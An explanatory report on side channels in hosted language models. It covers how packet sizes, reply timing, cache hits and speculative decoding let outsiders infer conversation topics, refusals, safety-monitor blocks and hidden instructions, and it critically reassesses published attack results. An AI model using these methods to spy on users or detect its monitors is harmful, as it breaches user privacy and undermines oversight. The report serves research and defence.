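# Side channels in language model serving and what they reveal about refusals, sensitive prompts and safety monitoring

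## What is a side channel in a served language model, and who can observe it?

A side channel is a measurable by-product of a computation, such as its duration or the size of a message, that reveals something about its content. The idea comes from cryptography, where researchers recovered secret keys from a chip's power use, radiation or computing time. Others later worked out which websites people visited from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. Language models that companies host and offer over the internet, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have side channels too. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks in language models, sorts the known attacks into those that time the generation of a reply, those that time a cache, and those that use network traffic to find the lengths of tokens (the words or pieces of words a model produces at each step).

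The signals come from ordinary engineering choices that make replies cheaper and faster. An observer can pick up these signals without breaking the encryption or breaking into the server.

### One request, from prompt to reply

The text that reaches a model is usually longer than what the user typed. NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* gives the example of a travel assistant that combines the user's question with fixed instructions, today's date and a list of local events. The user's device encrypts the request before sending it, but anyone along the route can still see when it was sent, how large it is and where it is going.

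The provider's software splits the text into tokens and queues the request. Serving engines, the programs that run models for many users at once, work in steps. In each step, the engine selects a batch of requests, runs the model once and releases the results. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) examines the code and documentation of ten schedulers from mainstream engines and finds that all ten work in steps and, by default, admit requests in order of arrival. Outsiders cannot see the queue, but waiting in it adds to the delay they measure.

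The model then reads the prompt, a phase that engineers call prefill. Longer prompts take more work to read. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the reply. The time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the reply. It includes time spent on the network, in the queue, on prefill and on any check that runs before the model starts.

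After prefill, the model generates the reply one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it. Generation time is therefore roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so an observer who knows only when generation began and ended can estimate the reply's length.

Most chat services stream their replies, sending each one in pieces while the model is still generating it. Some send every token in its own network message. Others put several tokens in one message, which we call token grouping (many papers call it token batching, which is easy to confuse with the batching of requests). An outsider can observe the size of each message in a streamed reply and the gaps between messages, but only one size and one delay if the reply isn't streamed. When the reply is complete, the provider records token counts, a status code and a charge, and the customer receives some of these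 too.

### Why encryption hides the words but not their length

Web traffic travels under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current standard, is blunt about the limit: "TLS does not hide the length of the data it transmits". Modern ciphers combine each byte of text with a byte of secret keystream, so a hundred bytes go in and a hundred come out, plus some fixed overhead. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write this as

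size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a constant. In TLS 1.3 it typically comes to 22 bytes: a 5-byte header, 1 byte for the type of content and a 16-byte tag that lets the receiver detect tampering.

Suppose a service wraps each token in 40 bytes of fixed formatting and streams "The", " weather" and " is", where the leading spaces belong to the tokens. The three messages are 43, 48 and 43 bytes long, and encryption adds 22 bytes to each, making them 65, 70 and 65. An observer who subtracts the fixed 62 bytes gets the token lengths, 3, 8 and 3. An observer who doesn't know the fixed part can still see that the middle token is five bytes longer than its neighbours. A single length doesn't identify a token, because "The", " is" and thousands of other tokens are all three bytes long. The information is in the sequence of lengths, which may run to hundreds of messages.

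TLS 1.3 lets the sender hide a message's true length by adding meaningless data, called padding, before encryption. But Rescorla leaves it to applications to decide when and how much to pad, and notes that robust protection will probably add delay and traffic. Padding also doesn't hide when messages arrive.

### Three speed-ups that matter later

While reading a prompt, the model computes intermediate results called keys and values for every token. A prefix cache (also KV cache) stores them, and the engine reuses them when a new prompt begins like an earlier one. In NVIDIA's example, one prompt begins "The quick brown fox jumps" and the next begins "The quick brown fox crosses", so the engine only needs to compute from "crosses" onward. In practice, engines match prompts in blocks, which are 16 tokens long in the open-source engine vLLM, and the match must be continuous from the start of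 the prompt. Reusing blocks shortens the time spent processing the prompt (prefill), so the first output token arrives sooner. The blocks can stay in the cache after the request ends, and Sun and Xiao report that providers describe retention times from about five minutes to 24 hours.

Request batching means processing several users' requests together on the same hardware. This is efficient because generating a token mostly involves moving data through memory rather than doing arithmetic, as the blog post *llm inference stack part1 physics of a request* (2026) explains, and one pass over the model's weights can serve many requests. The engine refills free slots at every step. vLLM's scheduler divides a fixed budget of tokens per step among the waiting work. One customer's long prompt can therefore slow another customer's reply, and a cache hit can speed up the requests queued behind it.

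In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single step. If four guesses are right, the user gets at least four tokens in the time of one step, but if the first is wrong, the user gets only one. Predictable text therefore arrives faster, so the timing of a reply depends on its content. An abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* calls these effects "data-dependent timing characteristics". Gordic's *Inside vLLM* covers all three techniques as components of a modern serving system.

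### Who can observe what

| Observer | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Network observer | Sizes, times and direction of encrypted messages; network addresses | The text; anything inside the server |
| Fellow customer | Replies to their own requests, with their timing, token counts, status codes and charges | Other people's prompts, replies or traffic |
| Co-tenant | How long their own program's operations take | The model's data, requests or replies |
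| Reader of logs or bills | Token counts, times, status codes and charges, sometimes the text itself | Whatever the records leave out |

A network observer can record encrypted traffic between a user and the service but cannot decrypt it. McDonald and Bar Or consider internet providers, government agencies and someone on the same coffee-shop Wi-Fi. Hiding the name of the service from these observers is hard. A TLS extension called Encrypted Client Hello conceals the site's name during connection setup, but the IETF, which publishes internet standards, cautions that unencrypted address lookups or the server's IP address may still reveal it. An internet provider also knows whose connection it is watching, so it can link even a rough guess about the topic to a person.

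A fellow customer is another user of the same service, who can send it requests and time the replies. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) assumes only this access, with no telemetry from the server, its processors or its scheduler. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), the task is to determine whether the shared server has already processed a candidate opening of a prompt. The fellow customer therefore needs a guess to test, and a positive result doesn't reveal who sent the prompt.

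Commercial providers also restrict cache sharing to one organisation, workspace or account. Sun and Xiao point out that resellers and applications often serve many end users through a single account, so strangers may still share a cache.

A co-tenant runs their own program on the same physical machine as the model. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) considers two tenants with separate graphics processors (GPUs) in one server. Neither can read the other's data, but both GPUs reach the machine's main memory through the same controller, so sustained traffic from the model slows the co-tenant's reads. The co-tenant never sends the model a request. This kind of access is available where operators rent out servers one GPU at a time or run unrelated jobs on one machine, but not through an ordinary chatbot account.

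Some observers have legitimate access to records, including the provider's staff, a company's administrators, and resellers that pass requests along. They need a side channel only if the records leave out the text of the conversation, as a bill with token counts does. They can detect a cache hit without measuring timing if a usage field reports how many tokens came from the cache. Sun and Xiao therefore count usage and billing among the things that a defence must keep the same whether or not the text was in the cache.

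### Five facts that might leak

Most research on these signals asks what a conversation was about. For a service with safety measures there is more to learn, namely how the service handled it. An interaction counts as safety-relevant here if at least one of these holds:

1. The topic was sensitive.
2. The model refused, meaning that its own reply declines the request.
3. A safety monitor blocked the request. A safety monitor is a classifier or second model that checks prompts or replies for harmful content, and a block is a stop that it imposes before or during the reply.
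4. The request went to a different model because of what it contained.
5. The provider flagged the conversation for review, by a person or by a slower automated check.

The five can easily occur separately. McDonald and Bar Or used questions about the legality of money laundering as their sensitive topic, and a model can answer those without refusing. A harmless prompt can draw a refusal, and a monitor can block a prompt that the model would have answered. Evidence that an outsider can detect one of the five is therefore only weak evidence that they can detect the other four. An outsider also can't tell which of them occurred just from seeing that a reply is short, since refusals, block notices and brief correct answers are all short.

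### Where the monitors sit

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, describe the usual arrangement as two filters around the model. A prompt filter checks the request before the model sees it, and a response filter checks the reply before the user does. Each is a separate model with its own running time, and when the filters run as external services each adds a network trip:

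delay = prompt filter + model + response filter + 2 × network trip

A provider can't stream a reply if its response filter needs the complete text. To keep streaming, the provider has to check the reply piece by piece, and the filter may then cut it off mid-sentence.

Monitors can also work during generation. Khatri and colleagues train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt. The probe runs alongside the model on the same machine, so they take the delay to be that of the slower of the two, which in practice is the model. A probe can also stop a reply early.

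Some checks run only after the reply has been sent, on stored conversations. These checks don't delay the reply, so a network observer or another customer can't detect them by timing it. A flag for review should therefore be the hardest of the five facts to detect from outside, though anyone who can read the provider's records may find it stated there explicitly.

### How to read the scores

Studies of side channels mostly report how well a detector separates two kinds of conversation. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that raise an alarm. Changing how much evidence the detector requires before raising an alarm can increase one while lowering the other.

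A detector's precision depends heavily on how rare the true cases are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of conversations on some topic and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Tested on 100 conversations of each kind, it raises 90 correct alarms and one false one, a precision of 99%. On a network where the topic comes up once per 10,000 other conversations, a million other conversations would come with 100 true cases. The same detector would then raise 90 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, a precision below 1%. For even half the alarms to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 of the other conversations.

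Small experiments cannot establish a false-alarm rate that low. A detector with no false alarms in 3,000 ordinary conversations could still, at 95% confidence, have a true rate of one in 1,000, or a thousand false alarms per million conversations. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading of their projection to a ratio of 10,000 to one for similar reasons.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall across all thresholds in one number, with a maximum of 100%. Random guessing gets an AUPRC equal to the share of true cases in the data. McDonald and Bar Or give this score as 50%, which is about right for the data they collected, with up to 10,000 queries on the target topic and 11,716 others (46% on the target topic). With one true case per 10,000 others, random guessing would score about 0.01%. AUPRC figures from data sets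 with different shares of true cases are therefore not directly comparable.

Balanced accuracy is accuracy calculated separately for each class and then averaged, so that common classes do not dominate. If a model refuses 5% of requests, a detector that labels every request "not refused" is right 95% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the same as random guessing. Song and colleagues use this measure for refusals. For caches, Sun and Xiao use a related measure called the advantage, which is the probability of predicting "cached" when the text is cached minus the probability of doing so when it is not. An advantage of 0 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0.9 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 95%.

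Neither number accounts for how rare refusals are. If a detector correctly classifies 95% of refusals and 95% of other replies, and the model refuses 1% of requests, then out of 10,000 requests the detector catches 95 refusals and raises 495 false alarms. About five in six of its alarms are therefore false.

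## What do the sizes of encrypted packets reveal about a conversation?

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, March 2024) first showed how much token lengths can reveal. It found that OpenAI, Microsoft and several other companies sent each token to the user as soon as the model produced it. When a token is sent alone, the size of the message reveals the token's length. Some services instead sent the whole reply so far again with each new token added, but the increase in size from one message to the next also reveals the new token's length.

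### From lengths to sentences

The same sequence of lengths can fit many sentences. Weiss and colleagues give the example "She has a ___ and a ___", which has nearly 800,000 grammatical solutions if one gap takes a four-letter noun and the other a five-letter noun. But an assistant would plausibly write very few of them, and the previous sentence usually narrows the choice further. So the team trained a language model to turn sequences of lengths into English, using more than half a million GPT-4 replies as examples and the previous sentence as context.

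The attack succeeded mostly because its model had learned the assistant's usual phrasing. The version trained on GPT-4's writing recovered the topic of 53% of opening sentences, while a version trained on general web text recovered only 5%. Assistants reuse stock openings for recipes, travel tips and warnings about their own limits, and these were among the easiest passages to recover. Weiss and colleagues suggest that refusals would be recognisable for the same reason, but their data contained none.

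People usually cite this work for reconstructing 27% of replies and inferring the topic of 53%. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unauthorised AI agents inside companies, repeats the numbers in that form. In fact both describe only the first segment of a reply, which is roughly its opening sentence. The average reply had between 12 and 13 segments, and the results for whole replies were much lower:

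| Text judged | Topic recovered | Nearly exact | Exact to the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First segment | 52.8% | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| Whole reply | 38.0% | 8.8% | 1.1% |

These figures come from 10,000 test replies and depend on cosine similarity, a score of up to 1 for how close two texts are in meaning. Weiss and colleagues count a reconstruction as nearly exact if it scores above 0.9 and the topic as recovered if it scores above 0.5. They chose the lower threshold after asking 100 people to judge 50 reconstructions. Most of the participants thought that reconstructions scoring above about 0.5 gave away the content or topic.

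The threshold is still generous. In one success, which scored 0.66, the original sentence was about how alcohol can harm liver function, and the reconstruction was about how it can harm sleep patterns. In another, a sentence about foods for "mental focus and productivity" was reconstructed as one about "weight loss and inflammation". An observer who wanted to know whether someone had a liver problem would have learned only that the conversation was about alcohol and health, and could not have told which words were wrong.

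The method's success rate also depended on the service and the subject. On captured traffic, it recovered the topic of 53% of first segments from OpenAI's marketplace of custom chatbots, 41% from Microsoft's Copilot, 38% from ChatGPT in a browser and 18% from OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. The rate fell from 53% to 28% for topics outside the training data.

Most of the companies that Weiss and colleagues contacted changed their systems within a month. *SkillWatermark* (2026), a paper on leaks from AI agents, says that padding and token grouping have since made the 2024 method ineffective. These defenses do much less to prevent the simpler inference of whether a conversation was about one particular topic.

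### Recognising a topic without the words

McDonald and Bar Or tested what packet sizes reveal about a conversation in Whisper Leak, published in November 2025. Two replies to the same question rarely match word for word, but they often have similar openings, lengths and structures, which affect the packet sizes. A classifier can learn these patterns without recovering any of the text.

The researchers had a language model write 100 phrasings of their target question, about the legality of money laundering, and sent each phrasing up to 100 times to each of 28 models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each. They added random extra spaces to make every prompt unique, so that caching would not distort the results. They trained three kinds of classifier on message sizes, on the time between messages, and on both, and tested them on 20 phrasings held out from training.

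The 100 target questions are about the law on money laundering. Typical ones are "Is money laundering a crime?" and "What are the penalties for money laundering under federal law?" Several only ask for confirmation that it is illegal, and none asks how to do it. A compliance officer or a student could have sent any of them. The experiment therefore measures whether an observer can recognise a sensitive subject, not a dangerous request. It also provides no evidence about blocks, because the researchers left out the few unrelated questions that a provider's content filter stopped.

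The table gives the AUPRC for each company's models, using whichever classifier and signals worked best (random guessing would score about 46%).

| Company hosting the model | Models | Best AUPRC | Estimated tokens per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2 | 99.9–100.0% | 1.0 |
| xAI | 2 | 99.0–99.9% | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 99.0–99.1% | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 98.3–99.4% | 1.0 |
| Groq | 2 | 97.6–99.7% | 1.0 |
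| Lambda | 2 | 97.7–97.8% | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 97.1–98.9% | 1.0 |
| Microsoft | 6 | 76.9–99.9% | 1.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 91.2% | 6.0 |
| Google | 3 | 81.9–84.0% | 17.7–55.8 |
| Amazon | 2 | 71.2–77.5% | 1.0–2.2 |

McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but their detailed results show 13 at 98.0% or more and 17 above 97%. The discrepancy hardly affects the overall finding.

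Where a service sent one token per message, packet sizes usually revealed more than timing did. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave 100.0%, while timing alone gave at most 64.3%. Google's Gemini models put many tokens in each message, so a 300-token reply would arrive in about 17 messages from Gemini 2.5 Pro and in five or six from the Gemini 1.5 Flash models. Each size is then the sum of many token lengths, and there are few sizes to compare. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, timing alone (83.4%) was more informative than size alone (78.5%).

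Token grouping is therefore a reasonable explanation for Gemini's lower scores, but not for Amazon's. Nova Pro sent about one token per message, as Mistral's models did, and still scored only 77.5%. McDonald and Bar Or mention differences in architecture as a possible cause but did not test this. Token grouping also doesn't explain the results for Alibaba's models, which grouped more than four tokens per message but leaked about as much as any others.

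The classifier's score seems to depend on how a company serves a model as well as on the model itself. For GPT-4.1 mini, it was 98.0% when OpenAI hosted the model and 89.7% when Microsoft did. Gaps of a few points may not mean much, however. When the researchers collected new data from Microsoft-hosted GPT-4o mini to test defences, the same type of classifier scored 97.5%, up from 91.3% on the original data.

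### Does 100% precision at 10,000 to 1 hold up?

The target topic would be far rarer on a real network than in the data McDonald and Bar Or collected, so they projected their results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic. They report 100% precision at 5%, 10% and 20% recall for 17 of the 28 models, and at 50% recall for eight of those. Microsoft concluded in a blog post about the work that an agency or internet provider watching traffic to a popular chatbot "could reliably identify users asking questions about specific sensitive topics".

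The projection uses a simple formula. If the detector wrongly flags a share f of unrelated conversations, then

precision = recall / (recall + 10,000 × f)

When a test produces no false alarms, the measured value of f is zero and the formula gives 100% at any ratio, even a billion to one. The 100% therefore means only that the detector raised no false alarms in the test, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many unrelated questions the test contained.

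Suppose the test contained all 11,716 questions. If the false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms among n questions is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n, the highest rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence. For 11,716 questions, that is about one in 3,900. With 10,000 other conversations for every target conversation, this rate would produce 2.56 false alarms per target. At 20% recall, the detector would catch 0.2 target conversations for every 2.56 false alarms, so its precision could be as low as 0.2 / 2.76, or 7%.

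Even this is too generous, because the researchers also used unrelated questions to train the classifiers. They don't state how many they kept for the test, but the number can be estimated from their projections. For four models, precision drops from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. Putting 10.5% into the formula gives a false-alarm rate of about one in 2,350, and a fifth of 11,716 is 2,343. It seems very likely that the test contained about 2,343 unrelated questions and that a single false alarm caused the whole drop. A test of that size raises the upper limit to 12.8 false alarms per target conversation.

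| Recall | Reported precision | Lowest precision if the test had 11,716 unrelated questions | Lowest precision if it had 2,343 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 100% | 7% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 100% (eight models) | 16% | 3.8% |

These are the worst cases the data allow, not estimates. The true precision may well be much higher, but the experiment is too small to determine it. A test would need about 150,000 unrelated conversations with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that at least half of the alarms are correct at 20% recall.

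The choice of questions is a further problem, and a larger sample of the same kind would not fix it. The unrelated questions cover topics such as rainbows, cell division, coding bootcamps and job interviews. A random sample like this probably contains few questions similar to the target, such as whether tax evasion is a crime. A classifier that had only learned to recognise short answers about criminal law could do almost as well in the test as one that recognised the target topic, but it would raise false alarms about law students.

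The recall figures have a similar weakness. Each test used up to 2,000 target conversations, but these repeated only 20 questions, all similar to the 80 used in training. The classifiers did recognise phrasings that were not in their training data, so *SkillWatermark* slightly overstates the problem when it argues that such methods work only as well as their training data covers the user's actual prompt. But nobody has shown that the classifiers would recognise a conversation in which someone describes a problem with a bank account and asks in passing whether it could count as money laundering.

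McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge part of this, cautioning that real performance depends on the actual traffic, the mix of topics and how far both differ from the training data. Microsoft adds that the amount and variety of the data limit the projections. Both still expect the threat to grow, and McDonald and Bar Or call their results a lower bound on what an adversary could do.

The best evidence that the attack could improve is that more training data helped. The researchers collected 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud, and every type of classifier improved as its training set grew. They also expect better classifiers to extract more information, and conversations with several turns to produce longer and more distinctive patterns, but they tested neither. An observer could also wait until the same person had several suspicious conversations. This would help if false alarms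 were spread randomly across people, but someone who often asks about financial regulation might trigger the detector repeatedly.

Whisper Leak acknowledges that noisy networks and more varied traffic could make the detector worse. "Lower bound" therefore fits how well classifiers can do in the laboratory, but not their precision on a real network, which could be far below the reported figure. The results also predate changes that OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft made to their services in response.

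### Reconstructing both sides of a conversation

A month before Whisper Leak, *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) returned to the harder task of recovering text, trying to reconstruct both the user's prompt and the reply. The abstract reports that the system recovers about 70% of the information in each conversation. The work came after the first round of fixes, and the paper notes that many applications still stream tokens one at a time even when the company supplying the model groups or pads them.

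The conversations came from two data sets. DDXPlus contains synthetic patients with symptoms and medical histories, which the researchers turned into prompts asking which disease on a list best fits the patient. LEDGAR contains clauses from contracts that companies filed with the US financial regulator. For each data set, the researchers prepared about 10,000 prompts with ten topic labels and ran them through six set-ups based on DeepSeek, GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3.

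Sorting the conversations by topic was 73% to 98% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing among ten equally common labels. For GPT-4o, this accuracy came almost entirely from lengths, since the grouping of tokens as they arrived gave only 10% to 11% by itself. With lengths, accuracy was 73% on medical and 81% on legal conversations when GPT-4o's programming interface sent tokens mostly in pairs, and 92% and 89% when a chatbot built on the same model sent them one at a time.

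Zhang and colleagues compared each reconstruction with the original using three measures of text similarity: how many characters need changing, how many words the texts share, and how close they are in meaning. The 70% figure is roughly the average of all three, not the share of facts that the observer learned. Two patient questionnaires that use the same template and differ in one symptom would score very high on all three measures, even if that symptom were the only thing worth knowing.

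The right comparison is with what the observer had before reconstructing anything. NetEcho first uses the traffic to pick similar conversations from a collection that the observer has made in advance, and only then tries to work out the actual text. Zhang and colleagues report the similarity at both stages. Averaged over the three measures and six set-ups, their results are:

| Text | Similar conversations from the observer's collection | After reconstruction |
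|---|---|---|
| Medical prompts | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Medical replies | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Legal prompts | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Legal replies | 0.63 | 0.83 |

The overall average score rises from about 0.60 to 0.71. Scores for medical prompts hardly improve, because the prompts were nearly alike to begin with. Scores for legal replies improve a lot, reaching about 0.95 in the best set-up, which is close to the original wording. At that level the attack does recover text from encrypted traffic, but this is the best result from twelve combinations of set-up and data set.

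Zhang and colleagues also report that the method succeeded on 95% of conversations, counting a success when the similarity, averaged over prompt and reply, reaches 0.5. But the conversations picked from the observer's own collection already have an average similarity of 0.69 for the medical data and 0.52 for the legal data, so many attempts would presumably have counted as successes before the reconstruction began.

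The observer in this study also has considerable advantages. They know which model the application uses, can send it their own prompts, and can record the resulting traffic. Zhang and colleagues plausibly suggest that the observer could be a curious co-worker who uses the same application. In the study, though, the conversations this co-worker records come from the same data set as the victim's, with the same templates and list of topics, whereas real patients describe their symptoms in their own words.

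In a harder test with 100 contract topics instead of ten, some of them rare, the classifier still identified the right topic 92% of the time for the chatbot and 80% for the programming interface. Building the collection of 80,000 samples for these topics cost $1,000. Reconstruction was worse for prompts unlike anything in the collection, but the similarity mostly stayed around 0.5 or higher.

All of these are closed-world tests, in which the observer already knows that the conversation is on one of the listed topics, so the problem of rare targets does not arise. They suit the case of an observer watching a specialised medical or legal application, where nearly every conversation is on the expected subject. They are weak evidence that an observer could pick out medical questions from the traffic of a general chatbot. Broader categories also seem harder to separate. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark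 and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used the traffic of the replies to sort unseen prompts into six general types with 67.4% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

### Agents leave larger traces

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, often by calling other software. Its traffic has more structure than a chat's because a web search, a generated image and a program running on a remote machine each produce messages of different sizes with different pauses between them. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgentPrint, a system for recognising agents from these patterns.

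AgentPrint identified which of 50 agents a person was using with an average F1 score of 0.866 across the agents. F1 combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. This was again a closed-world test, but the typical score stayed above 0.80 when the researchers added traffic from agents the classifier had never seen. They wrote prompts specifically to make each agent use its main functions. An email-writing agent would be harder to recognise if someone asked it a casual health question, because it would behave much like any other chatbot.

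The agents someone uses can hint at their occupation, since a regular user of a diagnostic agent may well be a doctor. The team tried to infer users' occupations from the agents they used over time, sorting occupations into 12 groups. For simulated users in jobs with high exposure to language models, the correct group was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.9% across all occupations. For 49 real participants, the figure was 69.1%, based on which agents they preferred to use. Three random guesses among 12 equally common groups would be right 25% of the time, so usage patterns do carry information about occupation, but a shortlist of three broad groups doesn't identify someone's job.

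*Detecting Shadow AI* notes that an observer needs a place on the network to record the traffic and a classifier trained for each agent and provider, and even then gets only a probable answer. An employer or internet provider already has access to the traffic. The classifiers may need repeated retraining, because an agent's traffic can change whenever its developer changes the tools it uses.

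## What does the timing of a reply reveal?

Even if a service hides the sizes of its messages, an observer can see when they arrive. The total duration of a reply depends mostly on how many tokens the model produced. When a reply is streamed, the observer can also see the pattern of short and long gaps between messages, which depends partly on how predictable the text is.

### Duration and the number of tokens

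For a reply of n tokens,

generation time ≈ time to first token + n × time per token

Suppose the first token takes half a second and each later one takes 20 milliseconds. A 30-token answer of one or two sentences takes about 0.5 + 30 × 0.02 = 1.1 seconds, and a 600-token explanation takes about 12.5 seconds. An observer who knows the service's usual speed can estimate that a 12.5-second reply contains about 600 tokens.

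The estimate is only as accurate as the assumed speed. If the servers are busy and each token takes 40 milliseconds, the same 12.5 seconds is only 300 tokens. Network delays matter much less, since an extra tenth of a second changes the estimate by five tokens. The time to first token also varies, but it is a small part of the total in a long reply.

Song and colleagues measure a reply's duration from a neighbouring GPU rather than from the network. They time how long the model's traffic to main memory lasts, and use that to estimate the reply's length and guess whether the model refused.

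### Inferring a language or a verdict

An observer learns the most from the number of tokens when they already know what the application does. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) studies translation and classification services that send each reply in one piece. It assumes an observer who sees the lengths of the encrypted request and reply and the time between them.

The length and timing of a translation reveal its target language because tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, split some languages into shorter pieces than others. Developers build tokenizers from text in which some languages are much more common, and a sentence in a rarer language usually breaks into more and shorter tokens. Each language therefore has a typical number of bytes per token. Since the time a reply takes is roughly proportional to its number of tokens, dividing its length in bytes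 by its duration gives a rough measure of bytes per token.

The researchers ran three open translation models on a cloud server in Oregon and sent them English sentences from Ohio. Using timing, they identified the target language with an average precision of 83.2% for Tower (nine languages), 75.8% for M2M100 and 81.3% for MBart50 (twelve languages each). Precision was 100% for Chinese and Russian on all three models. It was only 52% to 68% for Spanish, and fell to 34% for Portuguese on MBart50, because the Romance languages have similar profiles.

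These figures assume that the observer has recorded 50 translations by the same person into the same language. For Tower, even with exact token counts, precision was 48.0% after one translation, 66.3% after ten and 82.5% after 50. The length of the reply relative to the request gave about 70% precision by itself, and adding token counts improved this by about 12 points.

In the classification tests, a model chose one of two labels and then explained its choice. One task was to decide whether two arguments took the same side. If a model tends to write longer explanations for one label, the reply's duration is a clue to which label it chose. Using exact token counts from the open model Gemma 2 9B, Zhang and colleagues guessed the label with 63% to 67% precision across 12 tasks, compared with 50% by chance.

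The application's prompt could strengthen or weaken this clue. Developers often include a few worked examples in a prompt. Precision rose by about 15 points on average when the examples gave longer explanations for the label that already tended to get longer ones, and fell to 55% when they did the opposite. The best-known result, 74.7% for GPT-4o timed over the internet, comes from tests with the first kind of example, so it reflects conditions that favour the observer. Zhang and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that a system explaining which rules a text broke could reveal how many it broke.

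On machines that handled one request at a time, timing worked almost as well as exact token counts, and the correlation between token count and generation time was at least 0.987. For GPT-4o the correlation was only 0.370, so a linear fit to token count explained about 14% of the variation in time. The service's time per token varied more than twofold, while network latency varied by about 30%, so the servers were probably the larger source of error. An observer with an account can partly correct for this by checking how fast the service is running. On one of five days this improved precision by 6 points, but when conditions were stable it made little difference.

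### Hidden reasoning adds to the wait

Reasoning models generate hidden text before they write the visible answer. At 20 milliseconds per token, 2,000 hidden tokens add 40 seconds to the wait. If the service doesn't stream, the total time includes both hidden and visible tokens, so an observer can no longer work out the answer's length from the duration alone.

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) measured this delay in 80 trials. He found that a user who steered the model's reasoning could learn a secret from the application's instructions by timing the reply. Green deliberately made the amounts of reasoning very different, so the result doesn't show how much the delay would vary between ordinary questions, or what a network observer could learn from it. OpenAI told Green it could not reproduce the report. Anthropic saw no security implications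 but said it might warn developers in its documentation.

### Why predictable text arrives faster

Rhythm carries information mainly because of speculative decoding, which produces more tokens per step when the text is easy to guess. The next token after "1 + 2 =" is easy to guess, and the one after "log(53.5) =" is not. If each guess is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the system makes k guesses per step, then

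average tokens per step = 1 + p + p² + … + pᵏ

The 1 is the token that the large model supplies in every step. With four guesses, text that is 90% predictable advances by about 4.1 tokens per step, and text that is 50% predictable advances by about 1.9, so the more predictable text arrives roughly twice as fast. Real guesses aren't independent, so the formula is only a rough guide.

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) found a difference of about this size in a commercial service. They timed the first 100 tokens of GPT-4's replies to easy requests, such as counting to 100, and to hard ones, such as writing a program to check for prime numbers. The June 2023 version was equally fast on both. A later preview of GPT-4 Turbo was 10% faster on the easy requests than on the hard ones, and the version released in April 2024 was twice as fast on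 the easy ones. Carlini and Nasr could not tell which technique OpenAI was using, but the speed depended on the text.

They then tested whether the gaps between messages could reveal what a conversation was about:

| Setting | What the observer had to decide | Correct | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 through the API | Which of two known prompts the user sent | 94.7% | 50% |
| Open systems, long conversations | Medical advice or coding help | 89.5–99.8% | 50% |
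| ChatGPT website, one reply | Medical advice or coding help | 79–82% | 50% |
| ChatGPT website, one reply | Which of ten languages | 48–49% | 10% |

One of the two known prompts asked for the first 50 numbers in order and the other for 50 random numbers, so the replies differed in predictability nearly as much as possible. In one plot, the timing of the two kinds of reply looks alike at first. From about the 50th token, the ordered numbers arrive in a repeating pattern of one delay and two very quick tokens, while the random numbers keep their earlier timing.

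Medical and coding conversations are a more realistic pair, but they also differ greatly in style, and the observer knew that every conversation was one or the other. The website results come from a classifier that used message sizes as well as timing, and they are based on only 40 questions, each asked 20 times. If repeats of a question appeared in both the training and the test data, the classifier could have learned to recognise particular questions instead of their topics.

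Carlini and Nasr also used message sizes with Claude 3 Opus. At first they could distinguish the two known prompts only 60% of the time, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one message, which disturbed the timing. They could infer the number of tokens in each message from its size, and correcting for this raised their accuracy to 100%.

### Recognising questions from a known list

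When a system sends all the tokens from one step together, correct guesses also produce larger messages, so the sequence of sizes shows where the text was easy to predict. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) points out that this information leaks through message sizes and the boundaries between steps, not only through elapsed time. Making every token the same length wouldn't remove the leak, because the number of tokens in each message would still vary.

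In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tested how well this pattern identifies a question. They imagined a medical chatbot and an observer who knows the 50 questions patients might ask. They trained a classifier on up to 30 replies per question and tested it on five new replies per question.

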